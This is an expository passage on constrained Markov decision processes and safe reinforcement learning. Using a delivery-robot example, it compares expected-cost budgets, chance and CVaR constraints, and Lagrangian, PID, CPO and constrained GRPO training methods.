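So far every collision has had a cost of 1. Suppose the designer instead sets the cost according to the damage, and the robot can choose between two new routes. On one, 4 per cent of episodes end with a scratch that costs 1; on the other, 0.1 per cent end with a crash that costs 40. Both routes have an expected cost of 0.04, which is within the budget, so the solution to the CMDP is whichever route has the higher expected reward.

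The worst episodes on the two routes are very different. On the scratch route, each of the worst 1 per cent of episodes costs 1. On the crash route, a tenth of the worst 1 per cent cost 40 and the rest cost nothing, so the mean cost of the worst 1 per cent is 4.

A budget does limit large costs to some extent, as long as no cost is negative. If $C$ is the total cost of an episode, Markov's inequality says that for any $a > 0$,

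$$\Pr(C \ge a) \le \frac{\mathbb{E}[C]}{a} \le \frac{d}{a}.$$

Because costs are never negative, the average cost is at least $a \Pr(C \ge a)$. With a budget of 0.04, at most 4 per cent of episodes can therefore cost 1 or more, and at most 0.1 per cent can cost 40 or more. The two routes reach these limits exactly, so no tighter limits follow from the budget alone. The mean cost of the worst 1 per cent of episodes can likewise be as high as $0.04/0.01 = 4$, as it is on the crash route.

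Lowering the budget is a clumsy way to prevent disasters. To guarantee by Markov's inequality that a cost of 40 occurs at most once in 100,000 episodes, the designer would need a budget of 0.0004. That budget would also limit scratches, which cost 1 each, to 4 in 10,000 episodes, even though scratches were not a concern.

If costs can be negative, even this guarantee no longer holds. Suppose the designer assigns a cost of −1 to every episode without damage. A route with a 2 per cent chance of a crash then has an expected cost of $0.02 \times 40 - 0.98 = -0.18$, well within the budget.

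### Who bears the risk?

The average also runs over starting states. In the earlier example with two depots, the robot had 0.08 expected collisions per episode when it started at depot A and none when it started at depot B. That policy meets a budget of 0.04, but people near depot A face twice that rate.

Depot B had only a safe route, so there was at least a reason for the imbalance. Now suppose that both depots have all three routes. The robot can take Fast 40 per cent of the time at each depot, earning 6.4 at both. It can also take Fast 80 per cent of the time at depot A and never at depot B, earning 8.8 and 4, which again averages 6.4. The budget gives no reason to prefer the even split, and a learning algorithm may return either policy. (A chatbot can likewise concentrate its harmful answers on a few kinds of prompt.)

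A separate limit of 0.04 for each depot rules out the uneven policy. This does not reduce the average reward if both depots have all three routes. But if depot B has only the safe route, the average reward falls from 6.4 to 5.2, because depot A can no longer use depot B's unused allowance.

Each limit needs its own multiplier, so a limit at every state needs one multiplier per state. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning*, study this problem for agents that must never enter an unsafe state. They object to a single multiplier because it applies the same penalty everywhere, which can leave the agent too cautious in safe states and not cautious enough in dangerous ones. With continuous states there would be infinitely many multipliers, so a neural network has to estimate them, which makes training less stable.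 Multipliers already tend to lag behind the policy, rising only after it has become dangerous and falling only after it has become too cautious. In a network, a correction for one state also spreads to its neighbours, so safe states near a hazard may receive heavy penalties. Zhang and colleagues add a second penalty that reacts to violations immediately, and they train the network towards multipliers calculated separately. They report that these changes make training steadier.

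### Changing plans midway

A limit on an average can also conflict with itself as an episode unfolds. Haviv (1996), in *On constrained Markov decision processes*, showed that the only optimal policy may violate Bellman's principle. *On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints* works through his example, in which a process runs for ever and must spend at most 12.5 per cent of its time in bad states, on average:

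1. With probability one half, the process enters a region where it earns nothing and spends 20 per cent of its time in bad states. The agent has no decisions to make there.
2. Otherwise it reaches a state $y$, where the agent chooses between action $a$, which earns \$10 per step, and action $b$, which earns \$20 per step with 10 per cent of the time in bad states.
3. Planning from the start, the agent has to reject $b$, because $0.5 \times 0.20 + 0.5 \times 0.10 = 0.15$ exceeds the limit. Action $a$ is safe enough to meet it.
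4. Once the agent has reached $y$, it knows that it has escaped the first region. If it applies the 12.5 per cent limit afresh, $b$ is acceptable and earns twice as much.

This is called time inconsistency. The plan that was best at the start is no longer best later, even though nothing unexpected has happened. An agent that reconsiders at $y$ will choose $b$ every time, so its policy as a whole will exceed the original limit.

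In Haviv's example the original plan looks too cautious at $y$. The same paper has another example, about a lottery, in which it looks reckless. A person wants to be broke at most 30 per cent of the time on average. If they lose the lottery and live modestly, they will be broke 20 per cent of the time. Suppose that the chance of winning is 1 per cent. The winner's limit is then whatever the losing case leaves over, which is

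$$\frac{0.30 - 0.99 \times 0.20}{0.01} = 10.2.$$

Nobody can be broke more than 100 per cent of the time, so this limit has no effect, and the optimal plan is to squander the winnings. The problem is more worrying for a safety budget than in Haviv's example, because designers often most want protection in unusual situations. The delivery robot can meet its budget of 0.04 even if it collides every time in a situation that arises in 4 per cent of episodes, as long as it has no other collisions.

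One reply is to accept the original plan. It remains optimal for a modified limit, which at $y$ is $(0.125 - 0.5 \times 0.20)/0.5 = 0.05$, as explained in the discussion of Bellman's principle. Chow and Pavone (2015), in *A Time Consistent Formulation of Risk Constrained Stochastic Optimal Control*, build this modified limit into the agent by adding the remaining risk allowance, or "risk-to-go", to the state. Each decision then also sets the allowance for every state that may come next. The agent no longer has a reason to change its plan, but the plan is the same, so the lottery winner still squanders the money.

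Haviv preferred to apply the limit to every run rather than to the average over runs. *Multichain Markov decision processes with a sample path constraint* (1991) had already studied such limits, which hold with probability one. Under a limit of this kind, the lottery winner could no longer squander anything. But in Haviv's own example no policy would satisfy it, because half of all runs spend 20 per cent of their time in bad states whatever the agent does.

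*On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints* concludes that a limit should apply only to the consequences of decisions. The designer would exempt the region where the agent has no choice and apply the 12.5 per cent limit to what follows $y$. Action $b$ is then acceptable from both points of view, but the process now spends an average of 15 per cent of its time in bad states, which will not satisfy someone who cares about the total.

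Gan and Mandal's *Subprocess-Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2026) turns a similar idea into a general model that limits the expected future cost after every history that can occur. The limit may depend on the current state. The motivating case is a robot that arrives at a narrow passage near people, where a low average risk at the time of deployment gives little assurance of safety. In Haviv's example, the designer could set a limit of 20 per cent for the hopeless region and 12.5 per cent at $y$.

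Those limits have to differ between states. Just before an unavoidable collision, the expected number of future collisions is 1. A limit of 0.04 after every history would therefore forbid any policy that could reach such a state, which in many tasks would mean forbidding all risk. Gan and Mandal's model gives stronger protection than a single budget, but the designer has to justify many more limits.

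The best reply depends on what the limit is for, as with the earlier objection about independence. If a regulator allows a fleet a certain number of collisions per year, the operator should keep to the original plan, since replanning midway would exceed the total. If the limit is meant to protect the people who meet the robot, the risk that matters is the one they face from that point on, however unlikely the meeting was.

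### Limits on single episodes

A designer who is worried about the tail can limit it directly. A chance constraint sets a maximum probability $\delta$ for episodes that cost more than $b$:

$$\Pr\nolimits_\pi(C > b) \le \delta.$$

An almost-sure budget is the case $\delta = 0$, so no episode that can occur may cost more than $b$. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average cost over the worst stated fraction of episodes. Chow and Pavone, who call it average value at risk, define it through quantiles. The value at risk $\mathrm{VaR}_\tau(C)$ is the smallest cost that at least a fraction $\tau$ of episodes do not exceed, and

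$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C) = \frac{1}{1-\alpha}\int_\alpha^1 \mathrm{VaR}_\tau(C)\,d\tau.$$

With $\alpha = 0.99$, this is the mean of the worst 1 per cent. The table applies each kind of limit to the scratch and crash routes.

| Limit | Scratch route | Crash route |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cost at most 0.04 | Passes (0.04) | Passes (0.04) |
| At most 1% of episodes cost more than 0.5 | Fails (4%) | Passes (0.1%) |
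| Mean of the worst 1% at most 2 | Passes (1) | Fails (4) |
| No episode costs more than 1 | Passes | Fails |

The chance constraint in the table allows the more dangerous route because it counts the episodes above its threshold, but not how far above it they are. It would still allow that route if the cost of a crash were 40,000 instead of 40. A CVaR limit depends on the size of the worst costs. It also implies a chance constraint, because if the worst 1 per cent of episodes have an average cost of at most 2, no more than 1 per cent of episodes can have a cost above 2.

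The definition is worth checking, because some papers use the name CVaR for something else. *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (Jiang, Mai and colleagues, 2023) uses it for a limit on the expected excess over the budget, $\mathbb{E}[\max(C-b, 0)]$. With $b = 1$, the expected excess is 0 for the scratch route and 0.039 for the crash route.

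Stricter limits reduce the best reward the delivery robot can earn. On its three original routes, each episode has at most one collision, so every limit sets a maximum probability of collision $p$, and the best reward is $4 + 60p$ for $p$ up to 0.10. A chance constraint of 4 per cent is equivalent to the budget of 0.04 and gives a reward of 6.4. Lowering it to 1 per cent reduces the reward to 4.6. If the worst 1 per cent of episodes may average at most 0.5 collisions, $p$ can be at most 0.5 per cent and the reward is 4.3. An almost-sure budget of zero collisions allows only Slow, with a reward of 4. If Slow also had a small risk of collision, no route would satisfy that budget.

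Limits on the spread or tail of the total cost do not remove time inconsistency, and a limit on the spread can make the agent cause extra harm on purpose. In an example by Chow and Pavone, the designer limits the variance of the total cost. The first step costs 0 or 10 with equal probability. If the second step always costs 10, the total is 10 or 20, with a variance of 25. If the limit is below 25, the agent has to incur a cost of 20 on the second step whenever the first cost nothing, so that the total is always 20. In another of their examples, a plan breaks a CVaR limit when judged at the start but meets the same limit in every state the agent can reach one step later.

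### Remembering the remaining budget

To limit single episodes, an agent generally needs a memory. Suppose that the robot passes two junctions, each with a shortcut that always scrapes it against a hedge, at a cost of 1. Under each of the following policies, the robot takes the first shortcut in half of all episodes and the second shortcut in half of all episodes:

| Policy | Expected cost | Episodes that cost 2 |
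|---|---:|---:|
| Toss one coin and take both shortcuts or neither | 1 | 50% |
| Toss a separate coin at each junction | 1 | 25% |
| Toss a coin at the first junction and do the opposite at the second | 1 | 0% |

All three policies have the same occupancy measure, so they are equivalent in the linear program for CMDPs. If no episode may cost more than 1, only the third is acceptable, and its choice at the second junction has to depend on its choice at the first.

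The usual remedy is to include the remaining budget in the state. It starts at $b$, and each cost reduces it. At the second junction, the robot then sees a remaining budget of either 1, which allows the shortcut, or 0, which does not. The third policy needs no other memory. Gan and Mandal describe a similar practice in online services, where a service has an "error budget" for failures and its operators may stop releasing new software when the budget runs out.

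With the larger state, a chance constraint becomes an ordinary cost budget. The designer replaces the original cost with a new one that is 1 at the end of any episode whose total original cost exceeded its limit, and 0 otherwise. The expected total of the new cost is the probability of exceeding that limit, so its budget is $\delta$. *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control* (2026) uses a similar construction to turn a problem that limits the probability of leaving a safe region at any point during a task into a CMDP.

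Sauté RL, a method by Sootla and colleagues from 2022, uses the larger state to enforce almost-sure budgets. Once the agent has overspent, its reward becomes minus infinity, and an ordinary learning algorithm can do the rest. (In practice a program would use a large finite penalty.) Jiang and colleagues use a milder penalty. If $R$ is the reward of an episode, its score is

$$\begin{cases} R & \text{if } C \le b,\\ R - \lambda C & \text{if } C > b.\end{cases}$$

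The Lagrangian would subtract $\lambda C$ from every episode, including those within the limit. Jiang and colleagues prove that a large enough $\lambda$ gives a policy whose expected cost is within a budget, provided that some slack remains even when every episode stays within $b$. Raising $\lambda$ past another threshold guarantees that the policy satisfies a chance constraint. As $\lambda$ goes to infinity, the method approaches enforcing a budget with probability one.

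These guarantees cover feasibility, but the policy may still earn much less than it could. On the three delivery routes with a budget of 0.04, an episode overspends exactly when it has a collision, so the new score is the same as a fixed penalty. Jiang and colleagues' formula gives a sufficient coefficient of $(10-4)/0.04 = 150$. With that coefficient, the robot takes Slow every time and earns 4 instead of 6.4. Jiang and colleagues also prove that, with slightly different penalties, every $\lambda$ gives the best policy for some limit on the probability of overspending or on the expected excess. But $\lambda$ determines that limit, so the designer still has to find the right coefficient by trial and error.

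A later version of their paper, *Reward Penalties on Augmented States for Solving Richly Constrained RL Effectively* (2024), compares the methods on a small example with a cost limit of 4. Two paths earn 8 and cost 5, and a third earns 3 and costs 3. The almost-sure budget allows only the third path, so the agent earns 3. With the milder penalty, the agent earns 4 at a coefficient of 1.1. The Lagrangian needs a coefficient of 2.6 to get the same policy because it also penalises the path that is within the limit. The extra unit of reward arises because the comparison required the agent to take each path at least 10 per cent of the time under the penalties but not under the almost-sure budget. Without that requirement, the penalised agent would also earn 3. An exact solution for a limit on the expected cost would take the expensive paths half the time and earn 5.5.

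Tracking the budget also has practical drawbacks. The robot has to measure its costs after deployment, which Vamplew and Foale found to be a problem for multi-objective agents. The state space also grows. If costs are whole numbers and the budget is 10, each original state needs 12 versions, one for each remaining amount from 0 to 10 and one for an overspent budget. If costs are arbitrary decimals, the number of possible totals can double with every step.

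### How hard are the stricter limits to compute?

A linear program quickly finds the best randomised policy under an expected-cost budget. For the other kinds of limit, finding the best policy is NP-hard even if the policy may randomise, according to *Polynomial-Time Approximability of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan, 2025). *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves that even roughly approximating the best reward is NP-hard if the running total of cost must stay within the budget at every moment. The remaining option is to let the cost exceed the limit slightly.

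McMahan's algorithm does this for expected-cost, chance and almost-sure constraints, and for versions of each that must hold at every moment. It finds a policy that earns at least as much as the best policy within the limit and exceeds the limit by at most a chosen $\epsilon$. At each step, the agent has an artificial budget that it must divide among the possible next states. In the original two-depot example, the robot starts with 0.04 and can assign 0.08 to depot A and nothing to depot B, because $0.5 \times 0.08 + 0.5 \times 0 = 0.04$. It then plans at each depot with the budget assigned there.

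With many possible next states, there are too many ways to divide the budget to try them all. Even if each state could receive only one of two amounts, choosing the best division would be as hard as the knapsack problem, an NP-hard problem of choosing the most valuable set of items within a weight limit. McMahan's algorithm therefore considers the next states one at a time and rounds the running total after each, so it only has to track a moderate number of totals.

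The new algorithm runs in polynomial time if the costs are not too large and the number of constraints is fixed. McMahan's 2024 algorithm handled only one constraint and no chance constraints, which had lacked a polynomial-time method since they were introduced more than a decade earlier. The new algorithm also covers deterministic policies with several limits on expected cost, and mixtures of different kinds of constraint. If the number of constraints grows with the size of the problem, even finding a policy that nearly meets them all is NP-hard.

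This result is more theoretical than practical. For a chance constraint, it guarantees that at most a fraction $\delta + \epsilon$ of episodes have a total cost above $b + \epsilon$. If the designer tolerates disasters in 0.1 per cent of episodes, an $\epsilon$ of 0.001 could double that rate, so $\epsilon$ has to be much smaller. But halving $\epsilon$ multiplies the bound on the running time by 8 with a single expected-cost budget, and by about 500 with a chance constraint, because the state space grows too.

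McMahan's algorithm rounds budgets up, so the policy keeps its reward but may break the limit. Lu and Yi (2026), in *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates*, instead round the starting budget down and each cost up. A policy that passes their test meets the real limit, but the test may reject good policies whose costs often fall just below the limit. They also show that an agent learning the transition probabilities doesn't need separate samples for every level of the remaining budget, because the same estimates work for all of them. Their result assumes a separate method for solving the planning problem, so it doesn't remove the computational difficulty.

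Under limits on future costs, a policy with memory can earn more reward than any stationary policy. Gan and Mandal give an example in which two starting states, with limits of 0 and 1, lead to the same third state, where one action has a reward and a cost of 1. A stationary policy can never take that action, because it would break the limit for episodes that began in the first state. A policy with memory can take it in the half of the episodes that began in the second. Finding even a nearly optimal stationary policy is NP-hard for such problems, but if the policy may use its history, an algorithm can find one in polynomial time that comes close to the best reward and exceeds each limit only slightly. To follow such a policy, the agent needs to remember only a target for the reward and cost still to come, which it updates at each step.

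### When an average is the right measure

An expected-cost budget is a good choice when harms are small, frequent and independent, and the operator can compensate for them. Over 1,000 episodes on the scratch route, the total cost averages 40 and usually lies between 28 and 52, so an operator can plan for the repairs and pay for them. The total for the crash route also averages 40, but 37 per cent of 1,000-episode runs have no crash, and 26 per cent have two or more, at a cost of at least 80. The average describes the crash route well only for an operator that runs far more episodes and can survive a run with several crashes.

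Even for scratches, it matters whether failures are independent. Suppose that a faulty map makes every robot in a fleet scrape a wall on every trip, but only on 4 per cent of days. The expected cost per episode is still 0.04, as it would be if each trip had an independent 4 per cent chance of a scrape, but a fleet that makes 1,000 trips a day has 1,000 scratches on a bad day. Compensation also has limits. A company can leave an owner no worse off by replacing a traffic cone or paying for a dented door, but safe trips past everybody else do not offset a serious injury to one person.

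A single system may need several kinds of limit. In McMahan's example, a self-driving vehicle has a different kind for each of three costs. An expected-cost limit suits carbon dioxide emissions, because the damage depends on the total from all trips. A chance constraint suits wear and tear, because an occasional bad trip is tolerable. Fuel use has to stay within its limit at every moment of every trip, because a car that runs out is stranded whatever its average fuel use.

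## Algorithms that learn under a budget

A learning agent usually can't use the linear program, because it doesn't know the transition probabilities. Most algorithms for such agents start from the Lagrangian instead and learn the multiplier $\lambda$ along with the policy.

### The primal-dual method

A primal-dual method alternates between the policy (the primal variable) and $\lambda$ (the dual variable). Each round has three steps:

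1. Run the current policy $\pi_k$ for a batch of episodes and use the average cost as an estimate of $J_c(\pi_k)$.
2. Raise $\lambda$ if the estimate is above the budget $d$. Lower it if the estimate is below, but never past zero.
3. Improve the policy with an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm, using $r - \lambda c$ as the reward.

The usual rule for the second step is

$$\lambda_{k+1} = \max\bigl\{0,\ \lambda_k + \eta\,\bigl(J_c(\pi_k) - d\bigr)\bigr\},$$

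where the step size $\eta$ sets how strongly $\lambda$ reacts. The adaptive method that Tessler and colleagues tested on six simulated robots, Reward Constrained Policy Optimization (RCPO), works this way.

To trace the method on the delivery robot, suppose that the cost estimates are exact, that the third step always finds the best policy for the current $\lambda$, and that the robot takes Fast when Slow and Fast tie. The step size is 100 and $\lambda$ starts at zero. The robot takes Fast, which exceeds the budget by 0.06, so $\lambda$ rises by 6. This happens ten times, until $\lambda$ reaches 60:

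| Update | $\lambda$ | Route | Collisions per episode | Change in $\lambda$ |
|---:|---:|---|---:|---:|
| 0 | 0 | Fast | 0.10 | +6 |
| 1 | 6 | Fast | 0.10 | +6 |
| … | … | Fast | 0.10 | +6 |
| 10 | 60 | Fast (tie) | 0.10 | +6 |
| 11 | 66 | Slow | 0 | −4 |
| 12 | 62 | Slow | 0 | −4 |
| 13 | 58 | Fast | 0.10 | +6 |
| 14 | 64 | Slow | 0 | −4 |
| 15 | 60 | Fast (tie) | 0.10 | +6 |

From update 10 onwards, the same five steps repeat. The robot takes Fast in two of every five rounds, because $\lambda$ can return to 60 only if two rises of 6 offset three falls of 4. Over a full cycle, the robot averages 0.04 collisions and a reward of 6.4, the same as the best policy within the budget.

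But none of the policies in the table is the 40/60 mixture. A designer who stops training and deploys the latest policy gets either Fast, which exceeds the budget, or Slow, which is needlessly cautious. With a smaller step size of 10, $\lambda$ eventually stays between 59.8 and 60.6, but the robot still switches between the two routes. It also takes 100 updates for $\lambda$ to reach that range, and the robot takes Fast in all of them.

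If no policy can meet the budget, $\lambda$ rises without end, which serves as a warning. On the icy roads of the earlier example, even Slow has 0.05 collisions per episode, so $\lambda$ keeps rising by 1 per update after the robot has switched to Slow.

### Mixing the policies

The oldest remedy is to save the policies and draw one at random at the start of each episode. If the designer saves only the policies from one full cycle, the draw gives the 40/60 mixture exactly. If the designer saves every policy from the start, the mixture also includes the early rounds on Fast. After 100 updates, 46 of the saved policies are Fast and the mixture has 0.046 collisions per episode. After 1,000 updates, the rate falls to 0.0406.

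The designer has to mix whole policies, because averaging their action probabilities can turn two safe policies into an unsafe one, as the example with the dangerous lane showed. For a large neural network, this means storing many copies, so people tend to deploy only the last one. Mixing also doesn't prevent the robot from hitting people in training rounds on Fast, since it only averages those collisions with the rounds on Slow.

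Adding an entropy bonus breaks the tie between Slow and Fast, which makes the last policy usable. With only these two routes, a temperature of 1 and a step size of 100, the policy settles at choosing Fast 40 per cent of the time. At a temperature of 0.1, $\lambda$ oscillates again with a step size of 100 but settles with a step size of 50.

### Which should change faster?

The standard advice is to change $\lambda$ slowly. *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues, 2025) traces this advice to a 2005 paper by Vivek Borkar, which showed that $\lambda$ converges to its optimal value if the policy adapts on a faster timescale than $\lambda$ does.

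Csaba Szepesvári objects to this advice in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*. If $\lambda$ hardly moves, the policy has time to become the best response to the current $\lambda$, which is generally deterministic, and the robot flips between Fast and Slow as in the table. His objection is correct even though $\lambda$ does approach 60, because knowing that $\lambda^* = 60$ doesn't tell the robot how often to take Fast.

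The alternative is to let $\lambda$ react quickly while the policy changes slowly. In the extreme case, the algorithm picks the best $\lambda$ between 0 and some maximum $\lambda_{\max}$ for each policy. Yu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, describe this choice as "bang-bang" because $\lambda$ is 0 when the policy is below the budget and $\lambda_{\max}$ when it is above. Suppose $\lambda_{\max}$ is 100 and the robot changes its share of Fast by one percentage point at a time. Below 40 per cent, collisions carry no penalty, so the share rises, while above 40 per cent each collision carries a penalty of 100, so the share falls. The policy therefore stays within one percentage point of the right mixture.

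This works only if the robot can tell whether it is over or under budget. When it chooses Fast 40 per cent of the time, a batch of 100 episodes has 4 collisions on average, with a standard deviation of about 2, so the algorithm would choose between no penalty and the maximum almost at random. Practical methods therefore change $\lambda$ gradually and try to damp the oscillation.

### Damping the oscillation

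When the policy and $\lambda$ both change gradually, they behave like a weight on a spring. Let $p$ be the robot's share of Fast, with Slow for the rest. The Lagrangian's slope in $p$ is $6 - 0.1\lambda$, so if the policy follows this slope at a rate $\alpha$, then

$$\dot p = \alpha\,(6 - 0.1\lambda), \qquad \dot\lambda = \eta\,(0.1p - 0.04), \qquad\text{and so}\qquad \ddot\lambda = -0.01\,\alpha\eta\,(\lambda - 60).$$

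The last equation describes a frictionless spring. As long as $p$ stays between 0 and 1, $p$ and $\lambda$ circle the solution, $p = 0.4$ and $\lambda = 60$, without getting closer to it. This happens because $\lambda$ responds with a delay. It rises for as long as the robot is over budget, so it peaks just as the robot gets back within budget, and the robot then keeps getting more cautious even though it is already within budget.

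Engineers know this problem from thermostats and autopilots. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, describe the usual rule for $\lambda$ as pure integral control, because $\lambda$ is just a running total of past violations. In 2020, Adam Stooke, Joshua Achiam and Pieter Abbeel proposed a full PID controller, which stands for proportional, integral and derivative. Spoor and colleagues write it as

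$$\lambda_{k+1} = \bigl(K_P\,\xi_k + K_I\,I_k + K_D\,\partial_k\bigr)_+,$$

where $\xi_k = J_c(\pi_k) - d$ is the current violation, $I_k$ is the running total of violations (kept at zero or above), and $\partial_k$ is the latest increase in cost, or zero if the cost fell. The subscript $+$ replaces negative values with zero.

The proportional term makes $\lambda$ fall as soon as the violation shrinks, instead of only after the violation has ended. This damps the swings in the robot's share of Fast, which settles towards 40 per cent. The derivative term raises $\lambda$ while the cost is climbing, even before it passes the budget. However, the designer has three coefficients to tune instead of one. PID control also relies on a policy that changes gradually. A robot that always jumps to the best route for the current $\lambda$ will keep switching between routes under any controller.

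An augmented Lagrangian has a similar effect. It adds a penalty on the square of the violation, so the weight on cost becomes

$$\max\bigl\{0,\ \lambda + \rho\,\bigl(J_c(\pi) - d\bigr)\bigr\}$$

and changes with the policy even while $\lambda$ stays fixed. Suppose that $\rho = 2000$ and $\lambda = 0$. The robot increases its share of Fast until the weight reaches 60, which happens at 0.07 collisions, or 70 per cent Fast. The standard update then adds $\rho$ times the violation to $\lambda$, which gives $2000 \times 0.03 = 60$. In the next round, the weight is exactly 60 at the budget, higher above it and lower below it. The 40/60 mixture is now the only best policy, so the tie has gone.

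### Adjusting the multiplier after training

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues, whose patrol example showed that every policy can score the same even under the optimal weights, make use of the oscillation. They add $\lambda$ to the state and train one policy to respond optimally to every value of $\lambda$. After deployment, the agent keeps updating $\lambda$ from the costs it observes.

For the delivery robot, the trained policy is simple: take Fast if $\lambda$ is below 60 and Slow if it is above. With a step size of 100 and an update after every trip, a trip without a collision lowers $\lambda$ by 4 and a collision raises it by 96. In a typical cycle, the robot makes about ten trips on Fast, hits something, and then makes about 15 trips on Slow. That is one collision in 25 trips, or 0.04 per trip. (The true rate is slightly lower, because $\lambda$ can't fall below zero during a lucky run.)

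This method solves the missing mixture problem without coin tosses, and the robot's actual trips meet the budget in the long run. However, it needs a continuing cost signal, and it makes the robot's caution depend on its recent luck, so the risk to a pedestrian is highest when the robot has not hit anybody for a while.

### Constrained Policy Optimization

Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), the 2017 method by Achiam and colleagues, does not carry a multiplier from one update to the next. Instead, it solves a small constrained problem at every update. The problem uses the advantage $A_r(s,a)$, which is the change in expected return from taking action $a$ once in state $s$ and following the old policy $\pi_k$ afterwards, compared with following $\pi_k$ throughout. $A_c(s,a)$ is the same for cost. The new policy is

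$$\pi_{k+1} = \arg\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{s\sim\pi_k,\,a\sim\pi}\bigl[A_r(s,a)\bigr]$$

$$\text{subject to}\quad J_c(\pi_k) + \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\pi_k,\,a\sim\pi}\bigl[A_c(s,a)\bigr] \le d, \qquad \bar D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_k) \le \delta.$$

The left-hand side of the budget constraint predicts the cost of the new policy from the states the old policy visits. This prediction is reliable only when the two policies are similar, so the second constraint keeps the new policy within a "trust region" around the old one.

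For a neural network, even this small problem is too hard to solve exactly. CPO uses linear approximations of the reward and cost and a quadratic approximation of the divergence, solves the simplified problem, and then shortens the step if the sampled data show that it breaks a constraint. If the trust region contains no policy within the budget, CPO leaves reward out of that update and reduces cost as fast as possible.

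Suppose the delivery robot starts with 10 per cent Fast and 90 per cent Slow, and $\delta = 0.02$. With the quadratic approximation, successive updates raise the share of Fast to 16, 23, 32 and finally 40 per cent, the most the budget allows. If the robot starts at 80 per cent Fast, the share falls to 72, 63, 53, 43 and finally 40 per cent. The share does not oscillate in either case, and the last policy is the mixture the designer wants.

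CPO predicts cost exactly in this example because the task involves a single choice. In longer tasks the prediction is approximate and CPO can exceed the limit, though Achiam and colleagues prove a worst-case bound on the violation. Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026), who propose a rival method in *CSPO*, object that trust-region methods such as CPO require heavy computation and are sensitive to approximation errors. In their tests with a cost limit of 25, CPO finished above the limit on a hopping robot (28.1) and on three of four navigation tasks (26.9, 27.4 and 33.3).

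### When the algorithm rescales the rewards

So far, the weight on cost has had a clear meaning, in units of reward per unit of cost. Many training algorithms rescale the rewards before using them, which changes that meaning. An important example is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common method for training language models. It samples a group of answers to the same prompt, scores them, and gives each answer the advantage

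$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\sigma_R},$$

where $\sigma_R$ is the standard deviation of the scores in the group. An answer is therefore good or bad only relative to the others, and the developer doesn't need a second network to predict scores.

Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, add cost limits to this method. They use yes-or-no costs, so that a budget is simply the permitted share of violations, and they scale the weights on reward and costs to add up to 1. The obvious design is to compute the combined score $\lambda_R R - \lambda_C C$ for each answer and then normalise it. If $Z_R$ and $Z_C$ are the normalised reward and cost and $\sigma_S$ is the standard deviation of the combined score, the advantage works out as

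$$\frac{\lambda_R\,\sigma_R}{\sigma_S}\,Z_R \;-\; \frac{\lambda_C\,\sigma_C}{\sigma_S}\,Z_C.$$

The effective weights depend on how much reward and cost vary within the group. Changing one multiplier also changes $\sigma_S$, which changes the effective weight of every other term. Girgis and colleagues therefore normalise reward and cost separately before combining them as $\lambda_R Z_R - \lambda_C Z_C$.

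The difference can be very large. Suppose a group consists of ten trips on Fast that all earn the same reward, one trip has a collision, and the weight on cost is only 0.01. The collision is then the only source of variation in the combined score, and normalising rescales that variation to a standard deviation of 1, whatever the weight. The trip with the collision gets an advantage of −3 and the others get +0.33, the same as with a weight of 0.99. With separate normalisation, the advantages are −0.03 and +0.003.

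An experiment with fixed weights fits this explanation. Girgis and colleagues trained an agent to reach a goal on a 10 by 10 grid in which 20 per cent of the squares were lava. They tried nine weights on stepping in lava, from 0 to 1, and tested the trained policies over 1,000 episodes. When they combined the scores before normalising, even the smallest positive weight, 0.01, cut lava visits almost to their minimum, so raising it further had little effect. When they normalised first, visits fell gradually as the weight rose, and the agent reached the goal more often. They then repeated the sweep with a second penalty, weighted at 0.1, for letting the battery run low. With separate normalisation, the agent put less emphasis on avoiding lava at lava weights up to 0.5, as expected when two penalties compete. With the combined score, the second penalty made no visible difference.

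With adjustable multipliers and limits of 1 per cent on both costs, the combined version again kept violations near zero for most of training, although its multipliers were small. The other version used the permitted 1 per cent and performed more consistently across five runs.

However, whether combining reward and cost before normalising "distorts" the trade-off depends on what the weights are meant to represent. Within one group, combining first preserves the trade-off between raw reward and raw cost, since it divides both by the same number. If rewards have a standard deviation of 3 and collisions one of 0.3, a multiplier of 60 still makes one collision offset 60 units of reward, whereas normalising separately makes it offset 600. A designer who knows how much reward a collision should offset therefore has reason to be wary of separate normalisation. This matters less with a budget, because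 the algorithm can adjust the multiplier until the budget is met, but the final multiplier no longer gives the amount of raw reward that one collision offsets. Girgis and colleagues acknowledge that their version does not preserve the original Lagrangian exactly.

They also tested both versions on larger models. A model with 3 billion parameters learned to plan routes in a driving benchmark, with a target of 99 per cent for avoiding at-fault collisions, staying on the drivable area and driving in the right direction. On real scenes, normalising separately raised the share that stayed on the drivable area from 88.7 to 92.8 per cent and left the share without at-fault collisions almost unchanged at about 96 per cent. Neither version reached 99 per cent on either measure. PPO-Lagrangian, which applies the plain primal-dual method to the widely used Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) algorithm,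 had fewer collisions (98.6 per cent without one). It also scored better overall on artificial scenes that require the car to recover from an error, 0.536 against 0.516, but worse on real scenes, 0.737 against 0.774. The method's own developers made all these comparisons.

### Do automatic multipliers beat fixed ones?

In their 2019 Safety Gym paper, Ray and colleagues found that Lagrangian versions of standard algorithms could match or outperform CPO. They didn't examine how the multiplier affects the results.

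Spoor and colleagues compared fixed multipliers with automatically updated ones in a study they revised in March 2026. They did not invent any of the methods they compared, which makes their results more credible than most in this field. They used eight tasks from Safety Gymnasium, the successor to Safety Gym. In four, a simple robot navigates around hazards, and in the other four, a simulated body has to run without exceeding a speed limit. For each task, they trained PPO with 25 fixed multipliers between 0.1 and 10, ten times each. They then took the best fixed multiplier for two cost limits and compared it with gradient ascent (the plain primal-dual rule) and a PID controller. They trained 2,480 agents for 35 million steps each.

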